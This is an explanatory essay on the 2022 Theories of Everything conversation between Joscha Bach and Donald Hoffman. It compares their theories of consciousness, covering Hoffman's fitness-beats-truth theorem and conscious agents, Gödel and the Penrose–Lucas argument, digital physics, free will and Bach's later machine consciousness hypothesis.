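# Joscha Bach and Donald Hoffman on Consciousness and Computation: The 2022 Theories of Everything Debate

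## The two theories before the conversation

On 7 February 2022, the podcast *Theories of Everything* released *Donald Hoffman Λ Joscha Bach on Consciousness, Free Will, and Gödel*, a conversation of about two hours and twenty minutes between two cognitive scientists with opposing theories of the mind. Joscha Bach holds that minds are computations that brains carry out and machines could carry out too. Donald Hoffman holds that consciousness is fundamental and that the physical world, including brains, is an interface through which conscious beings interact. The host, Curt Jaimungal, studied mathematical physics at the University of Toronto. On his show's page, *Theories of Everything with Curt Jaimungal*, he says he accepts a smaller audience in order to go into detail.

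The video was labeled a "theolocution", Jaimungal's word for a joint conversation between guests he has already interviewed separately. It was a dialogue with no motion or vote. Theories of Everything lists chapters on the definition of consciousness, spacetime, Gödel's theorems and free will, and the last chapter gives each man's thoughts on the other's work.

Bach has a doctorate in cognitive science and has built computational models of motivated decision making, perception and concept formation. He held research posts at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard, and by 2021 he was a principal AI engineer at Intel Labs. Hoffman's background is in vision research. Ferriss (2022), in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, introduces him as professor emeritus of cognitive sciences at the University of California, Irvine, with a PhD in computational psychology from MIT and more than 120 scientific papers.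 One of his doctoral supervisors was David Marr, who held that vision computes the real properties of surfaces, a view Hoffman's later work argues against.

*Computation*, in the broad sense that Bach favours, covers anything that can be described as a set of distinguishable states plus rules for moving between them, such as a traffic light. In the narrow sense, it means whatever a Turing machine can do. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised device that reads and writes symbols by following a finite table of rules.

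*Computational functionalism* is the view that having a mind, including being conscious, consists in carrying out the right computation. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, because adding depends on which steps occur, not on what performs them. Functionalists think the same is true of seeing and being in pain. If they are right, minds have *substrate independence*, meaning that the same mind could run on neurons, silicon or anything else that supports the same organisation.

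*Idealism* takes experience as its starting point and must explain matter from there. Most scientists work in the opposite direction and ask how matter produces experience.

### Bach: the world and the self as models

Bach had already appeared alone on Jaimungal's show, Theories of Everything, in October 2020. That episode, *Joscha Bach on Intelligence, Existence, Time, and Consciousness*, includes chapters on his own model of control, attention and reflective recall, on Hoffman's theory (for a couple of minutes), and on the Chinese Room. In this story by the philosopher John Searle, a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of it. Searle meant it to refute the idea that running a program could be enough for understanding.

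Bach explains the reasoning at length in a transcript from the following spring, the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021). He describes a mind as a system that predicts the information reaching it by building a global model. The model consists of quantities that can each vary within a permitted range, and fixed, computable relationships that constrain their values with respect to one another. The outside world sets some of the quantities, for example at the retina or the skin, and the model makes the next set of values predictable. Bach thinks human perception works this way. In computing terms, the mind is software and the nervous system is the machine that runs it.

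Bach concludes from this that nobody experiences the world directly. In his view, the universe supplies patterns that do not depend on what anyone wants, and the mind divides them into separate things because a world of things is easier to predict. The division tracks what is salient and what compresses well, so it is not arbitrary, but the things do not exist apart from it. He says the underlying reality is a single state of the universe that keeps changing. When the physicist Aguirre asked how he knew, Bach replied "I don't" and added that he had found no simpler explanation.

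Bach explains the self in the same way. The system represents the agent whose behaviour it controls, and "I" refers to that representation. He says "you are a story inside of that mind about that agent."

Bach defines consciousness as "the control model of our attention", the representation a system uses to track and steer what it attends to. In the first layer of this model, a person holds certain features steady as currently the case, which allows other features to vary and memories to form. The second layer represents the attending itself, so that the person knows whether they are attending to, say, a sensation or a memory. In the third, the attending process checks that it is the one doing the attending. Bach thinks brains need this check because cortical processes partly organise themselves and can drift. When this checking loop stops, he says, people space out and often fall asleep.

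This description makes no reference to neurons, so it allows for machine minds. Bach argues in the Future of Life Institute conversation that a computer can build models from its own discrete sensory states, possibly at a finer resolution than ours, and he sees no limit that would keep those models below the human level. He also suspects that consciousness "is not that complicated". He thinks the hard part is perception, which is a model of the whole surroundings that updates in real time. In his view, a system that has such a model and faces a hard enough problem will end up also modelling its own relationship to the world.

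Bach explains why a system would come to represent itself as attending, but he does not establish that representing oneself as attending is the same as feeling something. Critics of functionalism usually raise this objection, and a definition cannot settle the dispute.

### Hoffman: perception as an interface

Hoffman also believes that perception constructs its objects, but he draws a more drastic conclusion. Hoffman and Prakash (2014), in *Objects of consciousness*, explain the interface theory of perception by comparing perception to a computer desktop. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle in the lower left corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular, and its bits may be scattered across the memory. The icon is useful because it hides these details and lets the user edit the document without having to deal with the computer's voltages. On this theory,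 space and time are the desktop of human perception, and physical objects are its icons.

A physicist who says that a solid table is mostly empty space still believes its atoms are real. Hoffman and Prakash go further. They hold that atoms, quarks and neurons are also icons, and that neurons therefore cannot cause experiences or anything else.

Hoffman and Prakash argue that we should take icons seriously but not literally. Dragging a blue icon to the trash can destroy a week's work, even though the file itself was never blue. This is their answer to the objection that Hoffman should be willing to pick up a cobra if it is only an icon. They make the same reply to Samuel Johnson, who kicked a stone to refute the idealist George Berkeley. A sore foot shows that the stone stands for something that matters to the kicker, but it doesn't show what that something is.

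They offer evidence from evolution. Gathering information about the world takes energy and time, so natural selection tends to favour creatures that gather less of it. More importantly, the payoff from a resource seldom rises steadily with its amount, as with salt, where both too little and too much can kill.

A small example shows why that matters. Suppose a territory can hold 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of some resource, all equally likely, and that these amounts are worth 1, 3, 3 and 1 points of fitness. A creature has only two percepts, red and green. If it sorts by quantity, it sees 1 and 2 as red and 3 and 4 as green. Both colors are then worth 2 points on average, so they don't help it choose between territories. If it sorts by payoff, 1 and 4 look red and are worth 1, while 2 and 3 look green and are worth 3. Given a choice between two random territories, the first creature averages 2 points.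 The second gets 3 unless both territories are red, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 2.5 even though it cannot tell the smallest quantity from the largest.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

The example conveys the idea behind Hoffman's best-known result, but the theorem makes a slightly different comparison. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which Hoffman wrote with Prakash, Stephens and others and which circulated as a preprint from 2017, gives both competitors the same percepts but different ways of choosing.

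The "Truth" strategy identifies the most probable state of the world behind each percept and assigns the percept that state's value. The "Fitness-only" strategy assigns each percept the average value of all the states that could lie behind it, weighted by their probability. Each strategy then picks the percept with the higher value.

The paper's example has three foods and two percepts, x₁ and x₂. The last two columns below follow from the paper's figures by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

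| Food | Share of all food | Fitness | Probability given x₁ | Probability given x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

A player using the Truth strategy takes x₁ to be food B and x₂ to be food C, and chooses x₁ because B is worth more. But x₂ is worth more on average, 6.6 against 5, because it offers a one-in-five chance of the excellent food A. A player using the Fitness-only strategy therefore chooses x₂ and wins.

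The theorem generalises this to all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities. The chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. This lower bound is one third for four percepts and about 98 per cent for a hundred, and it approaches certainty as n grows. The proof is short. Fitness-only can never have the lower expected payoff on its first choice, because it maximises the quantity the game uses to score both players. It can fail to dominate only where the two strategies favour the same percept, and the paper puts the chance of that at 2/(n − 1).

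How much this shows about perception depends on two choices in the set-up. The first is which strategy Fitness-only competes against. Truth loses because it uses only its single best guess about the state of the world and discards the probabilities of the other states. A creature that kept all those probabilities would know more of the truth and would choose exactly as Fitness-only does. The second is to weight all possible fitness functions equally, including very jagged ones that animals may never have faced. A version of this second concern had been presented to Jaimungal's audience before 2022. The chapter list for *Donald Hoffman on the fundamental nature of consciousness*, a solo interview on Theories of Everything, includes the uniform probability of fitness functions as a problem for Hoffman's view.

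The argument may also undermine itself, since it relies on evolutionary theory, which is about organisms and DNA, and Hoffman counts these as icons. Hoffman and Prakash reply that they need only the abstract process of variation, selection and retention, which does not depend on physical objects. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) presents the theorem more cautiously in its abstract, as a conditional: *if* perception involves inferring states of the objective world, then a strategy that ignores the true state does better. Read this way, the theorem is an argument against one theory of perception on that theory's own terms.

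### Creatures with many goals

The main objection concerns animals that want more than one thing. We can add two tasks to the example of the four quantities, one in which they pay 1, 1, 3, 3 and another in which they pay 3, 3, 1, 1. The creature that sorted by payoff can do no better than chance at either, because its red and its green are now worth 2 each on average. The creature that sorted by quantity, the accurate perceiver, earns 2.5 at both. Over all three tasks it averages about 2.33, compared with about 2.17 for the creature that sorted by payoff.

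Critics had been making this point in words for some time. A commentary for the Psychonomic Society, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, gave the example of a creature to which 25 and 75 of a resource look the same. If the ideal amount moved from 50 to 75 overnight, the creature would be ruined. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argued that in a changing environment even apparently useless information raises fitness, up to a point.

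Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, using the kind of simulation that Hoffman's group had used to support the interface theory. The paper came out eight months after the conversation with Bach. Each simulated creature mapped eleven quantities of a resource onto two colours, and its mapping counted as accurate ("veridical") if it preserved the order of the quantities. Populations of 1,000 evolved for 1,500 generations. The researchers excluded payoffs that simply rise or fall with quantity, which my toy tasks above would resemble, because such payoffs trivially favour accuracy.

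With a single task, accurate perception dominated in 8 per cent of the simulations, much as Hoffman's group would expect. It dominated in 12 per cent with five tasks, a majority with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Accurate perception could also dominate with few tasks if they differed enough. With two tasks whose payoffs barely overlapped, it dominated in every run, and with two that overlapped by half, it dominated in 91 per cent.

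Berke and colleagues state that the result assumes a creature's goals do not change how things look to it. They illustrate this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. If an apple looked different depending on whether a creature wanted to throw it or eat it, each goal could have its own interface. They also concede that a creature with more dimensions of perception than tasks could give each task its own dimension, though they think humans have far too many goals for that.

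In the preprint of their theorem, Prakash and colleagues gave an early answer to the worry about change. They point out that both strategies face the same fitness function at any given moment, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage however fast the function shifts. That is correct, but it doesn't address the simulations by Berke and colleagues, where every creature already chooses by expected payoff, as Fitness-only does. The mapping from world to percept evolves in these simulations, whereas the theorem holds it fixed. The theorem can therefore be true even if accurate mappings win.

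Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner replied directly in January 2023, in *Fusions of Consciousness*. They accept that organisms face countless payoff functions and say that the senses cope by clustering these functions into tens of thousands of objects. But they reject the premise of one fixed mapping, because someone who strokes a kitten perceives a visual kitten and a tactile kitten at once from a single stimulus, and attention can call up more detail from either. This shows that perception has several channels, but not that it has enough to serve every goal separately, as the interface theory requires on Berke and colleagues' reasoning. A simulation with several senses and many tasks would be the natural test.

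### Conscious agents

Even if the interface theory is entirely correct, it doesn't establish what lies behind the interface. Hoffman and colleagues write that physics and evolutionary theory are "silent" on that question. The fitness-beats-truth theorem would hold equally well if the world were made of unconscious matter that didn't resemble our perceptions of it. Hoffman's claim that reality is conscious is a further hypothesis, and his case for it depends on separate mathematics.

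Hoffman and Prakash, in *Objects of Consciousness*, model their approach on Turing's. He proposed a simple formal machine and conjectured that it captures everything computable. They propose a simple formal "conscious agent" and conjecture that it, or a network of such agents, can represent every property of consciousness. An agent has six components, written (X, G, P, D, A, N):

- X is the set of experiences the agent can have, and G the set of actions it can take.
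- P, D and A govern perceiving, deciding and acting. Each is a Markov kernel, a rule that gives, for each present state, the probability of each next state. In the finite case a kernel is a table whose rows sum to 1.
- N is a counter.

Each trip round the loop starts with the world, W, in some state. P turns that state into probabilities for the agent's possible experiences, and one of them occurs, perhaps a bitter taste. Given that experience, D assigns a probability to each possible action, such as 0.9 to spitting out and 0.1 to swallowing. The agent takes one of these actions, and A then gives the probabilities for the new state of the world. The counter goes up by one, and the loop begins again.

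W is not one of the six components, which leaves open what it is. If it were the physical world, the theory would contain two kinds of things, experiences and matter. Hoffman and Prakash avoid this with the hypothesis that W consists entirely of conscious agents, which they call conscious realism. In the simplest case there are two agents, and each is the other's surroundings. The first agent's action kernel is then the second's perception kernel, and vice versa, so what one does is what the other experiences. Their counters run in step. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, a survey of formal theories, accordingly describes the model's metaphysics as idealistic.

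Hoffman and Prakash anticipate the objection that most mental processing is unconscious, which seems odd if consciousness is all there is. They answer that we are not directly aware of a friend's mind, yet it would be a mistake to conclude that the friend is unconscious. The same may be true of the parts of our own minds that we cannot inspect.

A harder problem is that nothing in the six components marks X as a set of *experiences*. A thermostat with a slightly unreliable sensor fits the same definition, since it also goes from readings to actions to a changed room, with probabilities at every step. Hoffman and Prakash even note that suitably joined agents can form a universal Turing machine. The mathematics describes how experiences might follow one another if they are fundamental, but the claim that they are fundamental needs a separate argument. Bach's opposing definition of consciousness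 as a model of attention has a similar weakness, since it describes how a system is organised without showing that the system feels anything.

Bach and Hoffman agree that the experienced world is a construction. Bach told Aguirre that everything that looks real takes shape inside the mind, and that the observer divides the universe into things. Hoffman could say the same of his icons. They disagree about what does the constructing. Bach's best model is that a nervous system finds regularities in patterns that reach it from outside. Hoffman regards the nervous system as another icon, which exists only while someone perceives it.

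## Where they disagreed: computation, Gödel, spacetime and free will

Bach and Hoffman spent nearly half of their conversation on computation, logic and the reality of numbers. Theories of Everything published a chapter list with the episode, and its start times give these approximate lengths:

| Start | Topic | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0:03:34 | Whether a theory of everything is possible; the definition of consciousness | 5 |
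| 0:08:32 | Whether spacetime is fundamental | 6 |
| 0:14:27 | Bach on mysterianism, telepathy and consciousness | 20 |
| 0:34:40 | Bach's way of reading the Bible literally | 7 |
| 0:42:01 | Physical world against computational world | 16 |
| 0:57:57 | Gödel, and redefining truth as what is provable or computable | 15 |
| 1:12:33 | Which parts of the mind make statements beyond computation | 1 |
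| 1:13:57 | Whether real numbers exist | 1 |
| 1:15:23 | Edward Lee's view that reality is not necessarily algorithmic | 19 |
| 1:34:02 | Hoffman on free will | 10 |
| 1:44:03 | Bach on free will, and whether a theory of everything exists | 13 |
| 1:57:10 | What would change in Bach's model if classical logic were correct | 11 |
| 2:07:42 | The Penrose–Lucas argument | 6 |
| 2:13:55 | Closing thoughts on each other's work | 6 |

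Mysterianism is the view that human minds cannot solve the problem of consciousness. The chapter titles list topics but not what either man argued, so the arguments below come from their own papers and other interviews.

### A universe made from integers

Bach's case for a computational world starts from physics. In a 2021 Future of Life Institute conversation, he argued that the most basic description of the universe is a set of states that changes, and that the rest of physics adds assumptions. We can arrange the states as if they formed a space, for example by folding a number line into a lattice. Information that travels across the lattice then looks like particles, and where a particle has no distinct location, we describe the general trend and call it a field. Each description works only at some scales. On this view, the underlying system is an automaton, a machine that moves from one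 configuration to the next by a fixed rule. Konrad Zuse, Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram had already proposed versions of this idea, known as digital physics.

Aguirre objected that the most successful physical theories, including quantum mechanics, rely on real numbers and smooth change, and that there is no obvious way to build digital versions of them. Bach replied that very large numbers of discrete parts behave almost smoothly, much as a computer game looks continuous. He expects the final theory of physics to use only integers. He also mentioned his informal survey at a physics conference in Banff, in which about 6 per cent of some 200 respondents were open to digital physics. He took this as a sign of growing support, though a single survey can't show growth.

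Bach objects to real numbers because they depend on infinite procedures. A short program can print the digits of pi for as long as it runs, but it will never print all of them. Bach concludes that no physical process can depend on having finished the calculation. Constructive mathematics is consistent with this limit because it allows only objects that a procedure can build, whereas classical mathematics treats the whole infinite expansion as already there. Bach illustrates the problem with classical mathematics using Hilbert's Hotel, which has infinitely many rooms, all full, and can still take a new guest if everyone moves up one room. He considers getting something from nothing in this way a bug.

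However, constructive mathematicians have real numbers. They define each one, including pi, by a procedure that approximates it as closely as anyone asks. They give up the assumption that two such numbers are always either equal or different, because two procedures can agree for a million digits and still differ at the next.

### Gödel's theorem and the meaning of truth

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. Suppose that such a system contains basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Then there is a sentence of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

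Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then built a sentence, called G, that holds exactly when no number encodes a proof of G. If the system proved G, some number would encode that proof. The system could then prove by calculation that the number does so, and would therefore prove the negation of G as well. So a consistent system does not prove G. This means no number encodes a proof of G, so on the usual reading G is true but unprovable in the system.

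This reading needs a notion of truth that goes beyond proof. The proposal in the episode's Gödel chapter is to drop that notion and call a statement true only if someone can prove or compute it. G is then no longer a truth that the system misses, because neither G nor its negation counts as true until someone has a proof. Bach had similarly told the Future of Life Institute that truth has a formal definition only inside formal languages, and that elsewhere we can ask only whether a model predicts well.

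Changing the definition of truth does not make G decidable. Heyting arithmetic, the standard constructive version of arithmetic, meets every condition of the theorem and so has undecidable sentences. A classical mathematician thinks such a sentence is true or false even though the system can neither prove nor refute it, while a constructive mathematician won't assert "G or not G" without a proof of one or the other. Heyting arithmetic proves the same sentences whichever of them is right. The new definition doesn't solve the halting problem either, which Bach treats as another view of the same issue. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop.

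The proposal also has to specify which proofs count. If only proofs in one fixed system count, G is not true, but it becomes provable once someone adds the system's consistency as an axiom. The enlarged system then has an undecidable sentence of its own. If any sound constructive proof counts, no formal system that we can recognise as sound contains all such proofs, because recognising its soundness would give us a proof of that system's version of G.

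Bach also says, wrongly, that Gödel found contradictions in mathematical languages that assume infinitely exact computation. In 1933 Gödel showed how to translate classical arithmetic into constructive arithmetic, so that a contradiction in the first would produce a contradiction in the second. Classical arithmetic therefore carries no greater risk of contradiction than constructive arithmetic. Bach's better argument is that constructive mathematics describes what a physical device can carry out.

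Bach's theory of mind probably doesn't depend on which logic is correct, because a brain that models its surroundings at a finite resolution doesn't need completed infinities. He said in the 2021 conversation that everything he could compute in physics before is still computable.

### The Penrose–Lucas argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can match the human mind. They imagined a machine M that proves exactly the arithmetic statements a person can prove. If M is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But the person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so the person can do something M cannot and is therefore not M. The same reasoning applies to any other machine. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

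The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if M is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. M can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, I would have to know that M is consistent, and M is by assumption as complicated as my entire mathematical ability. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if I am such a system, I can't prove mine.

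Penrose answered that mathematicians have good grounds to trust their methods. But such trust is weaker than proof and has been misplaced before. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic looked self-evident to him until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture, saying that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve.

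Bach replies differently, saying Penrose believes that people can do classical mathematics and computers can't, when nobody can perform its infinite operations. Bach says people instead write finite notation for them and find workarounds. That seems right, but a machine can manipulate the same notation, so one can reject Penrose's conclusion and keep classical mathematics.

Penrose's argument from Gödel would give Hoffman little support even if it worked. Penrose looked for the missing ingredient in the physics of the brain, but Hoffman regards the brain as an icon. Hoffman's agents can also compute anything a computer can.

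### Conscious agents as computers

A network of conscious agents has states (experiences and actions) and rules for moving between them, so it is a computation by Bach's broad definition. It also qualifies in the narrow sense. Hoffman and Prakash stated in 2014 that agents can be joined into universal Turing machines, and Fields, Hoffman and colleagues worked out how in *Conscious agent networks* (2017).

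They begin with the smallest possible network, which has one bit of experience and one bit of action. Its deterministic rules can leave a bit alone, flip it, or flip it depending on the other bit. Combining these rules gives 24 different behaviours, all of which repeat after at most four steps. None of them computes AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Every general-purpose computer needs this operation.

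Fields and colleagues solve this with the Toffoli gate, a standard gate in reversible computing. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. For example, 1, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, 1, while 1, 0, 0 stays the same. Enough Toffoli gates can compute any function from finite strings of bits to finite strings of bits, so one extra bit in each space is enough to supply the building block. A full Turing machine also needs unlimited memory, which here means an unlimited supply of agents or states.

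The paper takes this indirect route because it rules out plain AND, whose output doesn't determine its inputs. But AND satisfies the paper's own definition of a Markov kernel, because it gives every state exactly one successor, with probability 1. Universality is therefore even easier to reach than the paper suggests.

Hoffman's theory could still differ from a computation in four ways:

- **What the states are.** For Hoffman, the members of X stand for experiences. Fields and colleagues call them "formal tokens" of experiences. They also restrict the thesis that agents can represent every property of consciousness to formal properties, such as those of recall and attention, and exclude how anything feels. Bach could accept much of that.
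- **How many there are.** The 2014 definition allows a continuum of experiences, and so does The Trace Institute's *Whitepaper*, a draft from a group that develops Hoffman's theory. A Turing machine can only approximate an arbitrary point on a continuum. Fields and colleagues assume finite numbers of bits for their own analysis.
- **How exact the probabilities are.** A kernel may contain any real number between 0 and 1, including one whose digits encode which programs halt. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved in 1956 that a machine with access to a coin of such a bias can do more than a Turing machine. If the bias is computable, the coin adds nothing of this kind.
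- **Whether chance is basic.** Hoffman and Prakash take some of the probabilities to be real indeterminism in nature. Bach's automaton follows a fixed rule. Murphy (2026), in *When Stephen Wolfram Debated Donald Hoffman*, quotes a similar complaint from Wolfram, who told Hoffman on Jaimungal's show in June 2024 that he had never believed in theories with probability as a fundamental component.

Only the first of these concerns consciousness. Many physicists include a continuum, exact probabilities and irreducible chance in theories of unconscious matter.

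### Lee's objection

Under the video, Theories of Everything links to *Plato and the Nerd* (2017) by Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Lee thinks that people who call the universe a computer confuse a useful model with the thing it models. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the real numbers, and the same is true of the functions on the integers. Almost none of these functions therefore has a program, and Lee thinks it would be remarkable if nature confined itself to those that do.

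He also doubts that an experiment could settle the question. Every measurement contains noise, and Claude Shannon showed that a noisy channel carries only a finite number of bits in a given time. A finite record of measurements will always fit some digital model, whether or not the world is digital.

Bach had considered this problem in the 2021 conversation. He said that observations have finite resolution, and asked whether the limit belongs only to the observer or also to the universe. He answered that a universe implemented in any language has the limits of that language, and that we cannot talk consistently about a universe that isn't implemented. Years later he was still using the criterion "to be real means to be implemented" (Rutt, *EP 334 Worldviews*). This argument is about descriptions and doesn't show that the world contains only what a finite description can capture, so Lee is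 right that Bach has added an assumption.

Lee's counting argument also has a gap, because it makes a computable universe improbable only if all mathematically possible universes are about equally likely. Someone who expects nature to be simple will give simpler universes more weight. Hoffman's theorem relies on a similar assumption about fitness functions. Even if Lee is right about physics, minds may still be computations. Neurons are noisy, so the distant decimal places of a voltage are unlikely to affect what anyone thinks.

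### What lies beneath spacetime

Both men deny that the space we experience is a basic feature of reality. Bach says the geometry of spacetime describes the world well at certain scales but produces singularities, points where the equations break down, at others. Hoffman relies on a slogan from theoretical physics, "spacetime is doomed". In his abstract for Caltech's *Consciousness & Reality Colloquium* in 2023–24, he writes that spacetime has no operational meaning beyond the Planck scale, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Probing anything smaller would require concentrating so much energy that a black hole would form.

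Hoffman adds that physicists have found structures beyond spacetime, namely positive geometries and decorated permutations. Positive geometries are shapes from which one can calculate how particles scatter without following them through space and time, and decorated permutations classify such shapes. He argues that if spacetime is doomed, so are theories that consciousness arises from neural networks inside it.

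That last step is a mistake, because something can have effects without being fundamental. Temperature comes from the motion of molecules, but high temperatures still cook an egg. Similarly, if spacetime comes from something deeper, brains do too, and they may still produce consciousness. The argument has even less force against functionalism, which identifies a mind by its organisation. Bach gives up spacetime as a foundation but keeps computation.

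The new structures, called positive geometries, describe particle collisions mathematically, and nothing in them refers to experience. Hoffman therefore needs a separate argument that conscious agents underlie them. He and Prakash accepted in 2014 that they had to recover known physics as a special case and make new predictions.

Hoffman and Prakash started with two agents that each have two possible experiences and two possible actions, which gives sixteen joint states. If every kernel copies its input, the system is always in one of six cycles, with lengths of 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 4. The functions that describe these cycles have the same form as the wave function of a free particle. They therefore match the steps of the process to time and use the length of the cycle to define the particle's wavelength. They conclude that particles are vibrations of interacting agents. But functions of this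 form describe anything that repeats in steps, including the hand of a clock, so the match is not evidence that the repeating things are experiences.

The larger derivations are still unfinished. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Hoffman told Wolfram in 2024 that his group was trying to derive all of physics from conscious agents. The Trace Institute's draft lists special relativity, general relativity and the particles of the standard model among its conjectures.

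Bach agrees with idealists that we live in a dream, but says that the brain of a primate in a physical universe produces it. He suspects that people like idealism because it leaves room for magic, by which he means events that no lower-level process explains. That suspicion is unfair to Hoffman's mathematical programme, which tries to recover the known laws of physics.

### Free will

Hoffman and Prakash place free will in their model's decision kernel, D. They treat its probabilities as objective, "a true nondeterminism in nature", but are inclined to treat the probabilities in perception and action as reflecting only ignorance. On this view, an agent that tastes something bitter chooses freely whether to spit it out or swallow it.

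The obvious difficulty is that the same mathematics describes a weighted coin. If the agent swallows, the model doesn't explain why it did so on that occasion, and an unexplained event doesn't yet count as the agent's action. Hoffman could answer that choice, like experience, is basic and that the probabilities only describe it from outside, but then the kernel would represent free will without explaining it.

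The division between objective and subjective probabilities also becomes awkward when agents combine. If one agent passes its actions to a second, the two form a new agent whose decision kernel consists of the first agent's decision, the first agent's action and the second agent's decision, in that order. Hoffman and Prakash attribute the probabilities in the middle step to ignorance, so the new agent's free choice would consist partly of ignorance. In 2017, Fields and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the word "free" to decisions, actions and even the world's effects on the agent.

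They also show that an agent has no access to its own kernels, so it cannot find out by observation whether its decisions involve chance. The agents that make up a Toffoli gate, for example, follow strict rules, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, but they could not discover this about themselves. Hoffman's own theory therefore implies that an agent's feeling of freedom is not evidence that it is free.

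Bach's account of free will does not require indeterminism. In the 2021 conversation he said that people are not in charge of their own motivation, or directly of their own control. But they can pay attention, which produces models that inform what the whole organism does. The better someone understands this process, the more they can influence it. One of his examples is jealousy, which evolution may have favoured but which makes the individual miserable. A person who learns to detach from it will act jealously only when there is some other reason to.

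This is close to compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if every event has a prior cause, because freedom depends on what kind of cause produces an action. It accounts for the difference between a considered decision and a reflex, which Hoffman's probabilities do not. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks a free person could have acted otherwise in exactly the same circumstances.

Hoffman's position has since become less definite. In the Trace Institute's draft, a conscious agent has a single kernel, Q, for both its internal workings and its interaction with the world. It no longer has the separate decision kernel that represented free will in 2014. The draft says that the current theory "does not force a particular interpretation" of several concepts related to individual experience, and it leaves open what a self is.

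## Bach since 2022: consciousness as something a machine could run

Since the conversation with Hoffman, Bach has founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), a non-profit research group. Its guiding idea is the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, also the title of an essay by Bach and CIMC researcher Hikari Sorensen. According to Deep Tech Week's profile of the group, *California Institute for Machine Consciousness*, the hypothesis is that general-purpose computers with enough resources can implement consciousness "through self-organized second-order perception that increases global coherence".

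Bach presented the hypothesis in two parts at the Future Day 2026 event. According to the chapter list in Lifeboat's *Joscha Bach delivers “The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis” at Future Day 2026*, the first part is that biological consciousness is best understood as a self-organising algorithm. The second is that modern computers can recreate the self-organisation that led organisms to consciousness, using a layer of software that provides suitable conditions. Someone could accept the first part and still doubt the second, for example because nobody knows which conditions are suitable.

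### From many models to one experience

In *The Cognitive Scientist Who Says You Don't Exist*, an interview on the podcast *Into the Impossible*, Bach starts from the fact that nerve signals reach the brain without labels, so the brain has to sort them by comparing them. Two nerves that almost always fire together probably come from neighbouring patches of skin, and the brain can build a map of the body's surface from many such coincidences. Further layers find patterns in the map, such as something moving across the skin. Sight and hearing build their own models in the same way, and the deepest models merge into a single model of the present moment.

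Those models can conflict. When a ventriloquist speaks, the sound comes from the performer, but the puppet's mouth moves. The audience hears the puppet talk, so their brains have settled on one location. Bach thinks a brain needs a general procedure for resolving such conflicts, because its information is spread over billions of neurons. In his February 2026 interview with Jim Rutt, chairman emeritus of CIMC, he compared this procedure to a blockchain, in which many computers record the same transactions and must agree that each token is in exactly one wallet. Brain regions, however, model different parts of the world, so their results must be consistent without being identical.

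Bach thinks consciousness does this fitting. Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, compare the institute's ideas with their own theory. They describe the process as a "cortical conductor" that directs attention to conflicts between mental representations.

Agreement cannot be enough, since a blockchain also reaches agreement and few people would call one conscious. Bach's other ingredient is second-order perception, the perception that perceiving is happening. Someone looking at a cup perceives the cup and also has an immediate sense that seeing is happening. Bach says this sense is perceived, not inferred, and occurs at the same time as the perception it is about. It doesn't require a self. He told Rutt that in some dreams, in deep meditation and in states of flow, things simply happen, with no first person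 present. He treats the sense of being someone as a third layer.

Second-order perception would help with coherence, plausibly because a system can repair a clash between two models only if it registers them as models. If it took each one for the world, it would have nothing to correct. Bach compares the onset of the process to a combustion engine, which stutters, catches and then keeps itself running until it stalls. He therefore conjectures that consciousness is almost all-or-nothing, like pregnancy. People differ in what they are conscious of, but he thinks everyone has the same ability to experience the act of experiencing.

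### Consciousness before intelligence

Bach's "genesis hypothesis" holds that consciousness comes before intelligence, whereas many people imagine that it appears once a brain or a machine has become clever enough. He thinks people are born with a simple algorithm that organises itself and then helps the rest of the mind grow. A newborn has to discover space, objects and its own body from unlabelled signals, and it can do so only if its partial models start to agree. On this view, an infant is conscious long before it can reason, and an animal can be conscious without being very intelligent.

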